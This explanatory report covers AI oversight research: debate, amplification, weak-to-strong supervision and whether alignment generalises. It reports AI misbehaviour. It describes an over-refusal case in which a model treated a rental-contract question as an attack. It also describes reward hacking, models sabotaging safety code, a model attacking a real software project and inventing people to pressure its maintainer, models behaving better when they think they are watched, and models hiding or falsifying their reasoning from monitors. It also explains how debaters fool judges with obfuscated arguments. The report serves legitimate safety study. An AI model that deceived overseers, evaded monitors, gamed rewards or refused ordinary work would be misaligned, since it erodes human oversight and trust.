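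Specialists can't judge whether personal advice was good for the person who received it. To find out, a company could ask users to rate a conversation when it ends and again a month later, once they know how the advice turned out. A training method that raised the first rating and lowered the second would be producing flattery. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured something close to the first rating but had no measure like the second.

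Measuring how much human judgement still contributes would take a different experiment, which only a developer could run. The developer would train several copies of the same model, leaving one reward out of each (users' clicks, labellers' comparisons, AI feedback or automatic tests), and publish each copy's rates of sycophancy, invention and cheating. One more copy would be trained only to imitate excellent answers that cost as much to collect as the comparisons, a test that Stiennon and colleagues did not run in 2020. The extra training would have taken little computation at the time of InstructGPT, when RL used less than 2% as much as pretraining. It would take far more now, so a developer would probably start with a smaller model, although the largest ones might not behave the same way.

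## Whether people can supervise work they cannot judge

A labeller who can't tell a good answer from a convincing one can ask a specialist, until the AI is better than the specialists too. OpenAI's group never expected plain human feedback to work beyond that point. In his 2019 talk, Irving showed a slide where predicted and actual reward diverge at human level, then one where they stay together because AI systems help people supervise AI systems. He added that "human level" differs by task. People might become unable to judge an AI's mathematical proofs years before they become unable to judge its bedtime stories.

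### Three ways to help the judge

Christiano's proposal was amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described four processes that run at the same time:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions. The model answers each of them, and the person combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, because people's time is expensive.
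3. The second model takes the person's place and works through many more questions, with the first model still answering the subquestions.
4. The first model trains to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting anything.

At first the model answers at random, so the person has no help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for the model to answer, and the model learns those answers too. This continues only as long as a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Yudkowsky doubted that people could split up the hardest thinking this way.

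Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game they had come up with while trying to understand amplification better:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things.
4. RL trains both systems to win.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the first cannot rebut this. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because a system trained against a strong opponent should open with an answer it can defend. The rules let both systems give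 the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

DeepMind's version was recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Engineers first use ordinary human feedback to train an assistant on a narrow task that people can judge. People then use this assistant to help judge a second system that does a harder task, and the second system can help them judge a third. If the harder task is writing a fantasy novel, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and report how the characters develop, so that a person could rate the novel without reading all of it. Leike and colleagues warned that the list of checks has to be complete, because RL won't train the system to write an ending that makes sense if nobody checks for that.

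The three methods save the judge's time in different ways. Suppose a question splits into ten parts, each part splits into ten more, and each of those splits into ten again. That makes 1,000 small questions, and at five minutes each, checking them all would take about 83 hours. With amplification, a person handles one question and its ten parts at a time, relying on what the model has already learned about the levels below. In recursive reward modelling, assistants would check the ten main parts and report to the person. In a debate, one side defends the whole answer, and the opponent names the part that is wrong, then the faulty piece of that part, then the faulty piece of that. The judge decides only that last small question and never looks at the other 999, so the verdict can be trusted only if the opponent would have found a mistake wherever it was.

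### What complexity theory suggests

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly. For problems in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take far longer. Irving and colleagues compared P to tasks that people can demonstrate, and NP to tasks that people can't do but can judge, such as the simulated robot's backflip. Debate corresponds to the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

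Their example was counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can test whether one number is prime but can't count all the primes below a trillion. The first debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and the second debater says which. The first debater then divides that half in two, and so on. After forty rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it. If the first debater lied about the total, they will have had to lie about that number too.

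Amplification can solve the same class of problems by repeatedly splitting questions into subquestions. A short debate can still do more than a short amplification, because the person judging a debate doesn't have to think of the right subquestions.

Irving and colleagues called these results only analogies. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Debate also works poorly for some ordinary questions. Debaters who disagreed about the average height of seven billion people would need about 33 rounds to settle it by repeatedly halving the group. Irving suggested a shortcut in which one debater states an average, a person is picked at random, and the debater loses points equal to the square of the difference between that person's height and the stated average. The debater's best strategy is then to state the true average. Irving had only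 speculative ideas for a harder case, in which a forecaster expects rain because it feels like rain.

### How good the judge has to be

Irving expected that debate could align systems much stronger than the judge, provided the judge was good enough. Below that threshold, debaters would learn to exploit the judge's prejudices and mistakes, and debate would make the answers worse. He called this mostly an educated guess and said Christiano shared it.

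He also suspected that people are close to the threshold of reasoning ability that debate needs. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world within about 70,000. Perhaps human reasoning had just become good enough for knowledge to build on itself, in which case people may be only slightly above the threshold. The argument is suggestive at best, since the ability to build a civilisation may have little to do with the ability to judge a debate between superhuman systems.

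One known weakness is belief bias, which is accepting bad arguments for conclusions one already believes. The group hoped that training, better instructions or larger panels would help. If eleven judges make their mistakes independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Voting also doesn't remove a prejudice that all eleven share.

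Irving wanted to measure the safety margin of debate by finding the point at which the method failed. Researchers would choose questions with known answers and reward a successful lie more than a successful honest argument. They would then keep raising the reward for lying until honest arguments stopped winning.

### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

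A model can learn to answer questions without being given the final answers, and training remains stable even though the model partly learns from itself. The researchers said their puzzles could not show whether people can break real questions into smaller ones.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the researchers counted a picture as a loss if any of the nine false digits would have won. With only four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when they were random, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates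 under the same scoring rule.

The liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This supports the idea that debate works by holding a liar to one claim. But a liar arguing in words would have many more ways to mislead, since a pixel is either there or not and this judge had no opinions to flatter.

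### Debates between people

Language models couldn't hold a useful debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play all the parts, with two experts debating and a layperson judging. These experiments need no machine learning, but they do need someone who knows how to run experiments on people, so OpenAI advertised for full-time social scientists.

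Their own informal attempt showed how easily such a debate can go wrong. Two debaters argued about whether two classes of problem in computer science are probably equal. The layperson present believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions. By 2022 Irving thought the original design, which kept the judge silent until the end, had been a mistake, as he said in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*.

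Elizabeth Barnes, whom Irving had hired, ran a more serious series of debates in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky physics problems. One problem asked whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. It set the bar this high because honesty ought to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over guessing would not show.

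Free-form debates fell far short, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Liars dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from their weak points. So the team made each debater state a few definite claims and limited each new round to one disputed claim. Liars then used vague wording and later claimed whichever meaning suited them.

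Barnes and colleagues answered this with cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim, before it knew where the debate would go. A liar who hadn't settled on one meaning for the claim would give inconsistent answers. Engineers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so in some debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to an even larger class of problems, and it also seemed to help in practice.

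### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The next problem, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*, had no such fix. A liar builds a long argument for a false answer, with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake, and the liar doesn't know where it is either. The liar can then say that such a capable opponent would have pointed out any mistake.

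A liar can make an argument like this without any special insight. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two statements is false, but neither debater knows which. The liar can support each of them with two more statements of a similar kind. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false. A judge who checks fifty at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

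Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because true conclusions often need them too. If an honest argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and each step is 99.99% likely to be right, the whole argument is about 90% likely to be right. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, that falls to about 37%. The verdict depends on this small difference between steps, which no judge can reliably detect. A liar can also attack a sound argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

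Irving had anticipated this danger in his April 2019 slides, where Alice says that there are no black swans because Bob would otherwise have found one. Bob's failure is good evidence only if he is very good at finding swans, and the judge doesn't know whether he is. Barnes and Christiano later found that people can create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, for what seemed to be every physics question they had studied.

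They concluded that their original hope for debate had been "overly optimistic". They had expected debaters to establish the truth of an enormous argument by exploring a small part of it. They now thought that judges could trust only arguments small enough to check for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few. They also thought that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An experienced physicist may correctly reject an approach because it feels messy, but be unable to prove to a layperson that it is wrong. Amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer correctly.

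The evidence came from a small number of people and one kind of problem, and Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But a few human debaters found a trick that the researchers could not block, which matters because a method meant for superhuman systems has to work against the best tricks anyone can find.

### Summaries of whole books

While research on debate was stalled, OpenAI's team tried splitting a real task into smaller parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers compared summaries at each level, looking only at the text the model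 had been given. If they had needed to read the whole book, each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, after two labellers had read each one. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, a score that labellers also gave to some human summaries. But on average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. They often read like lists of events, and mistakes at the lower levels carried over into the levels above. Given only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character is asked for her hand in a dance, the model reported a proposal of marriage. Splitting a book into passages also works badly when a small detail early in a novel explains an event much later.

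The project also tested whether comparisons are a better use of money than good examples, a question left open by the 2020 work on summaries. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 human summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 human summaries, and comparisons took a third as long to collect as summaries. With half as much data, the two approaches were about equally good.

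A person can read a novel in a weekend and judge a summary of it. The experiment therefore showed that AI can reduce the time people need to supervise, which is easier than enabling them to supervise work they otherwise couldn't judge.

Christiano later admitted that he had underestimated, by about two orders of magnitude, how large models would need to be for debate and splitting to start working in interesting ways. He had expected models the size of Curie, a smaller member of the GPT-3 family, to be enough. Outside estimates put Curie at around 7 billion parameters, so a model a hundred times larger would have had about four times as many as the largest GPT-3. He thought this was the best argument against the value of his early work, because the researchers could have waited for better models and meanwhile worked on methods that suited small ones. The weak results before 2021 are also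 not much evidence about whether the methods work with strong models.

### Learning from a weak supervisor

In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked how much a strong model could learn from a supervisor who is often wrong, rather than how to improve the supervisor. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so they used GPT-4 in its place and a small model about as capable as GPT-2 in place of the human. The small model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels.

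They measured the share of the gap that GPT-4 recovered:

(s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak supervisor's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and c is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the strong model has recovered half the gap. A model that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would recover nothing.

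GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor on a range of language tasks. When the researchers changed the training to let GPT-4 keep its own answers where it was confident, it came close to GPT-3.5's level. It recovered much less of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own full ability when it had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF.

The comparison makes the method look better than it is, for at least two reasons. GPT-4 had read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, but no text by superhuman authors exists. A small model's mistakes may also be easier to correct for than a person's, which are often systematic. There is a separate dispute about whether good behaviour, and not just accuracy, carries over to stronger models. OpenAI broke up the team behind the study in May 2024.

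### Debate between AI systems, 2024 to 2026

Debate became practical once language models could argue. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave two AI debaters a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy on questions about the story from 60% without help to 88%, and weaker AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. But the debaters' advantage was that they had the text and could quote from it. Later studies found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

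A superhuman system's advantage would be that it understands more, so a test without a hidden text is more relevant. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran one with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so people's initial accuracy was close to or below the 50% expected from guessing.

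| Judge and method | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| One person, a single AI adviser | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% | 0.028 |
| One person, debate, then a related question | 51% | 58% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people but a single AI adviser didn't, as the 2018 proposal would predict. Carro and colleagues also wrote that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value was 1.0, which is no evidence for that. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, a lone judge who was right gave up the correct answer more often than a lone judge who was wrong adopted it. In more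 varied panels, the opposite happened.

The best human result, 65%, is far below the 90% that Barnes's team wanted. The tests differ, since these debates were very short and the judges could not ask questions, so the highest accuracy people can reach may be higher. But a judge who is wrong about a third of the time is too unreliable to depend on, even if the result is statistically significant. The mixed results for AI judges are also awkward for companies, which increasingly use models as judges.

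These debaters had not been trained to win, so they had not had the RL that would teach a debater to exploit its judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train debaters. In one, Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge and got more accurate answers in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues produced the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback does. A third study, by Elasky and colleagues, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

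*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also studied debate as a source of training rewards. It cites earlier work on critiques, in which larger models became better at finding faults while the faults in their own work became harder to find. Supervision therefore depends on whether models get better at finding faults faster than their own faults get harder to find.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight holds up as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer. They rated models as overseers and as opponents in four games, using Elo points as in chess. Overseers succeeded less often as their opponents got stronger. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much. When the overseen system had that advantage, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time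 in the other three games.

### Theory after the obfuscated arguments

Theorists have made more progress than the experimenters on Barnes and Christiano's problem. The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computation. But a liar could still use an obfuscated argument in debates that split a problem into parts. AISI summarises the problem in terms of complexity theory, saying that the liar's strategy takes little computation but forces the honest opponent to solve a far harder problem.

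Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague proposed a way round this in 2025. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, without having to find the flaw. To win, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is too high or too low. If an argument has 1,000 parts and one unknown flaw, the estimator can give every part a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't identify a wrong estimate and can't win with the flawed argument.

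The drawback is that some true answers may lose, because the guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments. Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that dishonest debaters could win if a judge makes the same mistake every time, and they suggested juries of varied judges as a remedy.

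### Irving's doubts and the companies' hopes

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models still become less accurate after a couple of turns of debate, while people can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He took this as a sign that current experiments don't yet resemble the superhuman case. He also said that no method in use definitely works at scale, and that he had no good solution to obfuscated arguments, which could affect any method that goes beyond what people can reliably check.

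He compared a weak judge to a weak opponent at Go. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. The same had happened to him on a smaller scale when he played too many games against beginners.

People at the companies have been more hopeful. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in December 2022 that researchers need only a system good enough to do alignment research, and don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He also argued that they can evaluate the system's research more easily than they could produce it. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described human-moderated debate as his team's main agenda. He hoped every answer people rely on would trace back to a case in which a person had fully understood why it was correct.

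According to Irving, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have models help supervise their own training, use character training to try to make them do it honestly, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this combination could work. If a perfectly good superintelligence could go back and supervise its own training, he said, today's algorithms might be enough. But the weaker model comes first, and nobody knows whether it is good enough to guide the stronger one.

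Obfuscated arguments are the main difficulty for Leike's view. Evaluating research is easier than producing it when a mistake shows up in an experiment or a proof checker. Evaluation may not be easier when the research is a long argument that a new system is safe, if every step looks right and the only way to test the conclusion is to switch the system on.

### A test with hidden answers

Mathematics is a good place to settle much of this, because a program can check answers that the judges can't. Researchers could collect hard statements that a proof checker has already shown to be true or false, and hide the results from the judges and debaters. They would train the debaters with RL to win, allow dozens of turns, and let the judges ask questions. Then they would repeat the test with stronger and stronger debaters and the same human judges.

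If the judges were right more than 90% of the time and stayed that accurate as the debaters improved, that would be strong evidence that people can supervise systems well beyond their own ability. If their accuracy rose at first and then fell, the peak would show how far debate can be trusted with those judges. Some of the false statements should come with long arguments whose flaw neither debater has found, because such arguments stopped Barnes's team and a success without them would not show that debate can handle them.

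A supervision method that works in mathematics might not work in economic policy or ethics, where there is no proof checker. Researchers could run a test closer to those fields by having AI systems debate what a policy will do, then waiting several years to see which was right. But Irving expects superintelligence in two or three years, so the results might come too late.

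## Whether good behaviour carries over to more capable models

Companies may build AI that people can't supervise before anyone has worked out how to do so. Safety would then depend largely on whether a model that learned to behave well while people could check its work keeps behaving well when they can't. Amodei and Irving disagreed about this at OpenAI, when no model was capable enough to make the question urgent.

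### The argument at the blackboard

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei sketched their positions on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that as models grew, their good behaviour would extend to situations outside the training data. Irving expected an abrupt change, or "phase shift", once models passed human level, and thought that data from before the shift couldn't show how a model would behave after it. This is Irving's account, recalled at least seven years later.

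More testing wouldn't reassure him. Suppose a company tests a model in 3,000 situations, chosen at random from those in which it will be used, and sees no serious failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this inference holds only if the tests and the real situations come from the same mix. Nobody can sample situations in which the model is far more capable than its testers, and running ten times as many tests would not change that.

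Irving thinks the transition to more capable models could go well or badly, depending on how well the model behaves at the start. A model that is close enough to being good may steer its further training so that its faults shrink, while one that is further away may cheat, earn rewards for cheating, and cheat more. To illustrate roughly, suppose each generation of models behaves badly 0.8 times as often as the last. A rate of 1% then falls to about 0.1% after ten generations. If the factor is 1.25, the rate rises to about 9%. Irving hopes the factor is below one for any model that starts out well enough, but fears that with some training algorithms it is above one wherever the model starts.

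Irving also rejected a more reassuring argument from Rohin Shah, a former colleague at DeepMind. Shah had suggested that companies would mostly train models on tasks lasting a week, or a month at most, and that models wouldn't learn to attempt a takeover of the world because it would take longer than that. Irving replied that Shah had confused the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model might write an outline in a week and complete each step in less than a week, while carrying out a plan that lasts for years. Irving also didn't see why a model that cheats in small ways would become good when it discovered that it could do something much worse.

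### Amodei's case for carry-over

Amodei's best argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He wrote that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the human writing in their pretraining data. He thinks later training mostly selects one or more of these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. If so, engineers don't have to foresee every situation. A model with an honest character might not need a separate rule for each kind of fraud, just as an honest accountant doesn't.

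This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's character training. Amodei reported that training at the level of character and identity is "surprisingly powerful and generalizes well", and he was fairly optimistic that it would hold up in new situations.

Amodei also disputed a common argument for pessimism, which holds that power helps with almost any goal, so a model trained on a great many goals should learn to seek power in general. He objected that this assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found models to be psychologically much more complicated. He had learned from more than ten years of working with AI systems that neat theories about generalisation are often wrong. That is as good a reason to doubt a neat theory in which good character survives as it is to doubt anyone who is certain of disaster.

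Amodei was talking about skills when he told Patel that broad training data had made GPT-2 generalise and that broad RL should do the same. A model's skills can carry over to new situations without its good intentions. A model that has learned to negotiate honestly with small suppliers might use the same skill to deceive a government.

By 2026 Amodei had moved somewhat closer to Irving's view, at least in print. He wrote that there was no way to know for sure whether character training would hold in new situations. He thought the training process was so complicated that it probably contained a vast number of traps, which engineers could deal with only once they knew about them. He expected traps to be particularly likely as AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do.

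Amodei called for more caution in his next essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies had to slow down. One of his reasons was the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. He thought a group of more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thought people could make AI's risks very small if they made the right choices.

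So both men now expect the transition to models beyond human level to be dangerous, but they still disagree about how strongly good behaviour before that point predicts good behaviour after it.

### What happened when OpenAI rewarded good behaviour

InstructGPT provided some early evidence of generalisation, but it had learned to follow instructions, and it did so on new kinds of request even when they were harmful.

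In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more direct test in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They trained a model on 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, including law, engineering and health, each designed to make good behaviour difficult. In one, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots brightened before visitors arrive in 50 minutes, which would mean changing the robots' software while most of them are working. A good answer proposes the least risky way to do it and states the remaining risk.

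These conversations made up 5% of the RL training, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model trained only on the standard mixture, with the same amount of computation.

| What the 5% rewarded | Tested on | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in all twelve fields | 53 separate evaluations | Better on 44, significantly so on 30; significantly worse on 3 |
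| Good behaviour in health conversations only | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17, significantly so on 14; significantly worse on 1 |
| General helpfulness, in the same conversations as the first model | 10 evaluations | No significant improvement |

The most striking result, in the second row, is that learning to be careful and honest about health made the model cheat less at programming. Its score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on a set of impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The third row rules out the explanation that any training on these conversations would have helped. On the same ten evaluations, the model rewarded for good behaviour improved significantly on seven.

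The good behaviour was also harder to undo. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on good behaviour fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. In another test, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A model that had trained on good behaviour then lost an average of 0.10 on three broader tests of alignment, while a model that had not yet had any RL lost 0.36. Ordinary RL, rather than the training on good behaviour, may account for some of that difference.

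This is good evidence that decent behaviour can spread from one subject to another, but weaker evidence for a single underlying character. If training mainly selected one persona, scores on different alignment tests should rise and fall together. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores was only about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. That was more than chance would produce, so the tests probably have something in common, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

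The experiment also compared models that started from the same point and trained with equal computation. It therefore tested whether good behaviour carries over between subjects, whereas Amodei claimed that it carries over to a more capable model. OpenAI's released models offer a hint about his claim. Their average scores on these traits rose as the models became more capable, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5.5 a year later. But OpenAI also changed its training over that period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from capability. Openness to correction remained one of the weaker traits, which is unfortunate because people would need it most if the others failed.

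### Bad behaviour spreads too

OpenAI's researchers got the idea partly from experiments in which bad behaviour spread instead. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. It recommended dangerous things to bored users and said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

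When Betley's team changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code had no such effect. The effect seems to have come from the model practising harm against someone who trusted it. It was also much weaker in GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, so greater capability did not protect against it.

That fine-tuning was artificial, because no company deliberately trains a model to sabotage its customers. In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers came closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL in environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on evaluations unrelated to the programming tests. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it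 tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF. The model behaved well again in conversations that resembled the RLHF training, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that tested the model only in such conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. According to Amodei, Claude had misbehaved more widely because it had been told not to cheat, cheated anyway, and concluded that it must be a "bad person". Anthropic now tells Claude to cheat whenever it gets the chance, because this helps the company find faults in its training environments.

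These results support Amodei's account of how models generalise, but they also make it less reassuring. If a small amount of training can shift a model's whole character, one overlooked fault in a programming environment can do more harm than its designers would expect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents had discussed, which shows that good examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them.

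### Cases where good behaviour stayed behind

Irving's distrust of generalisation comes partly from training models himself. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot trained mostly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at not saying racist things. The team then trained it on some poetry so that it could write verse too. It remained polite when answering factual questions, but readily wrote horrible racist poems.

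Irving's interviewer at 80,000 Hours objected that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a much more capable one would surely apply the rule to poems. Irving answered that he had recently asked Claude Fable an ordinary question about the rental contract for his home, and the model had refused, treating the question as something like a cyberattack. He accepted that generalisation probably improves as models do, but thought companies were relying on it too much.

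Poetry was new to Sparrow, so the poems may only show that it had not understood the rule. A more serious case involved a model that apparently did understand. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. The model went beyond the test and attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and inventing people to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

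When the institute later replayed the situation, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the testers asked the same model about such an attack separately, its answers often described the attack as harmful. This failure looks worse than Sparrow's because the model could state the right principle and still act against it while working on a task.

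Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they think someone is watching. According to Amodei, Anthropic had already seen this in a test model, which behaved worse when researchers altered its inner workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it.

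Models can also behave worse after seeing other agents misbehave. Vaid's November 2026 study of cheating covered 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and seeing the cheat rejected did little to prevent this. The agents also kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

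The models had the same abilities throughout Vaid's experiments, so his results don't show how greater capability affects behaviour. But companies increasingly use agents in large groups, and a model behaving well alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a large group.

### What employees say about unreleased models

The most capable models are inside the companies that build them, where outsiders can't examine them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them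 safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

As models improve, they reportedly get better at earning rewards by cheating. The most advanced ones are also reported to have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If these reports are right, the written reasoning that researchers have relied on to catch bad behaviour becomes less useful as the need for it grows.

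An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests. It said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The report gives no failure rates, doesn't describe the tests, and relies on anonymous sources. It still deserves some weight, because those sources have seen models that nobody else has. Irving suspects that optimism inside the companies is partly due to people who doubt that good behaviour will generalise being more likely to leave. The report complicates that suspicion, since plenty of doubters have evidently stayed.

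### Which of the two claims this evidence tests

None of these results comes from a model that surpasses humans in general ability. According to Mills, even the unreleased models had not far surpassed people in virtually every field. So no result so far confirms or refutes the phase shift Irving described at the blackboard.

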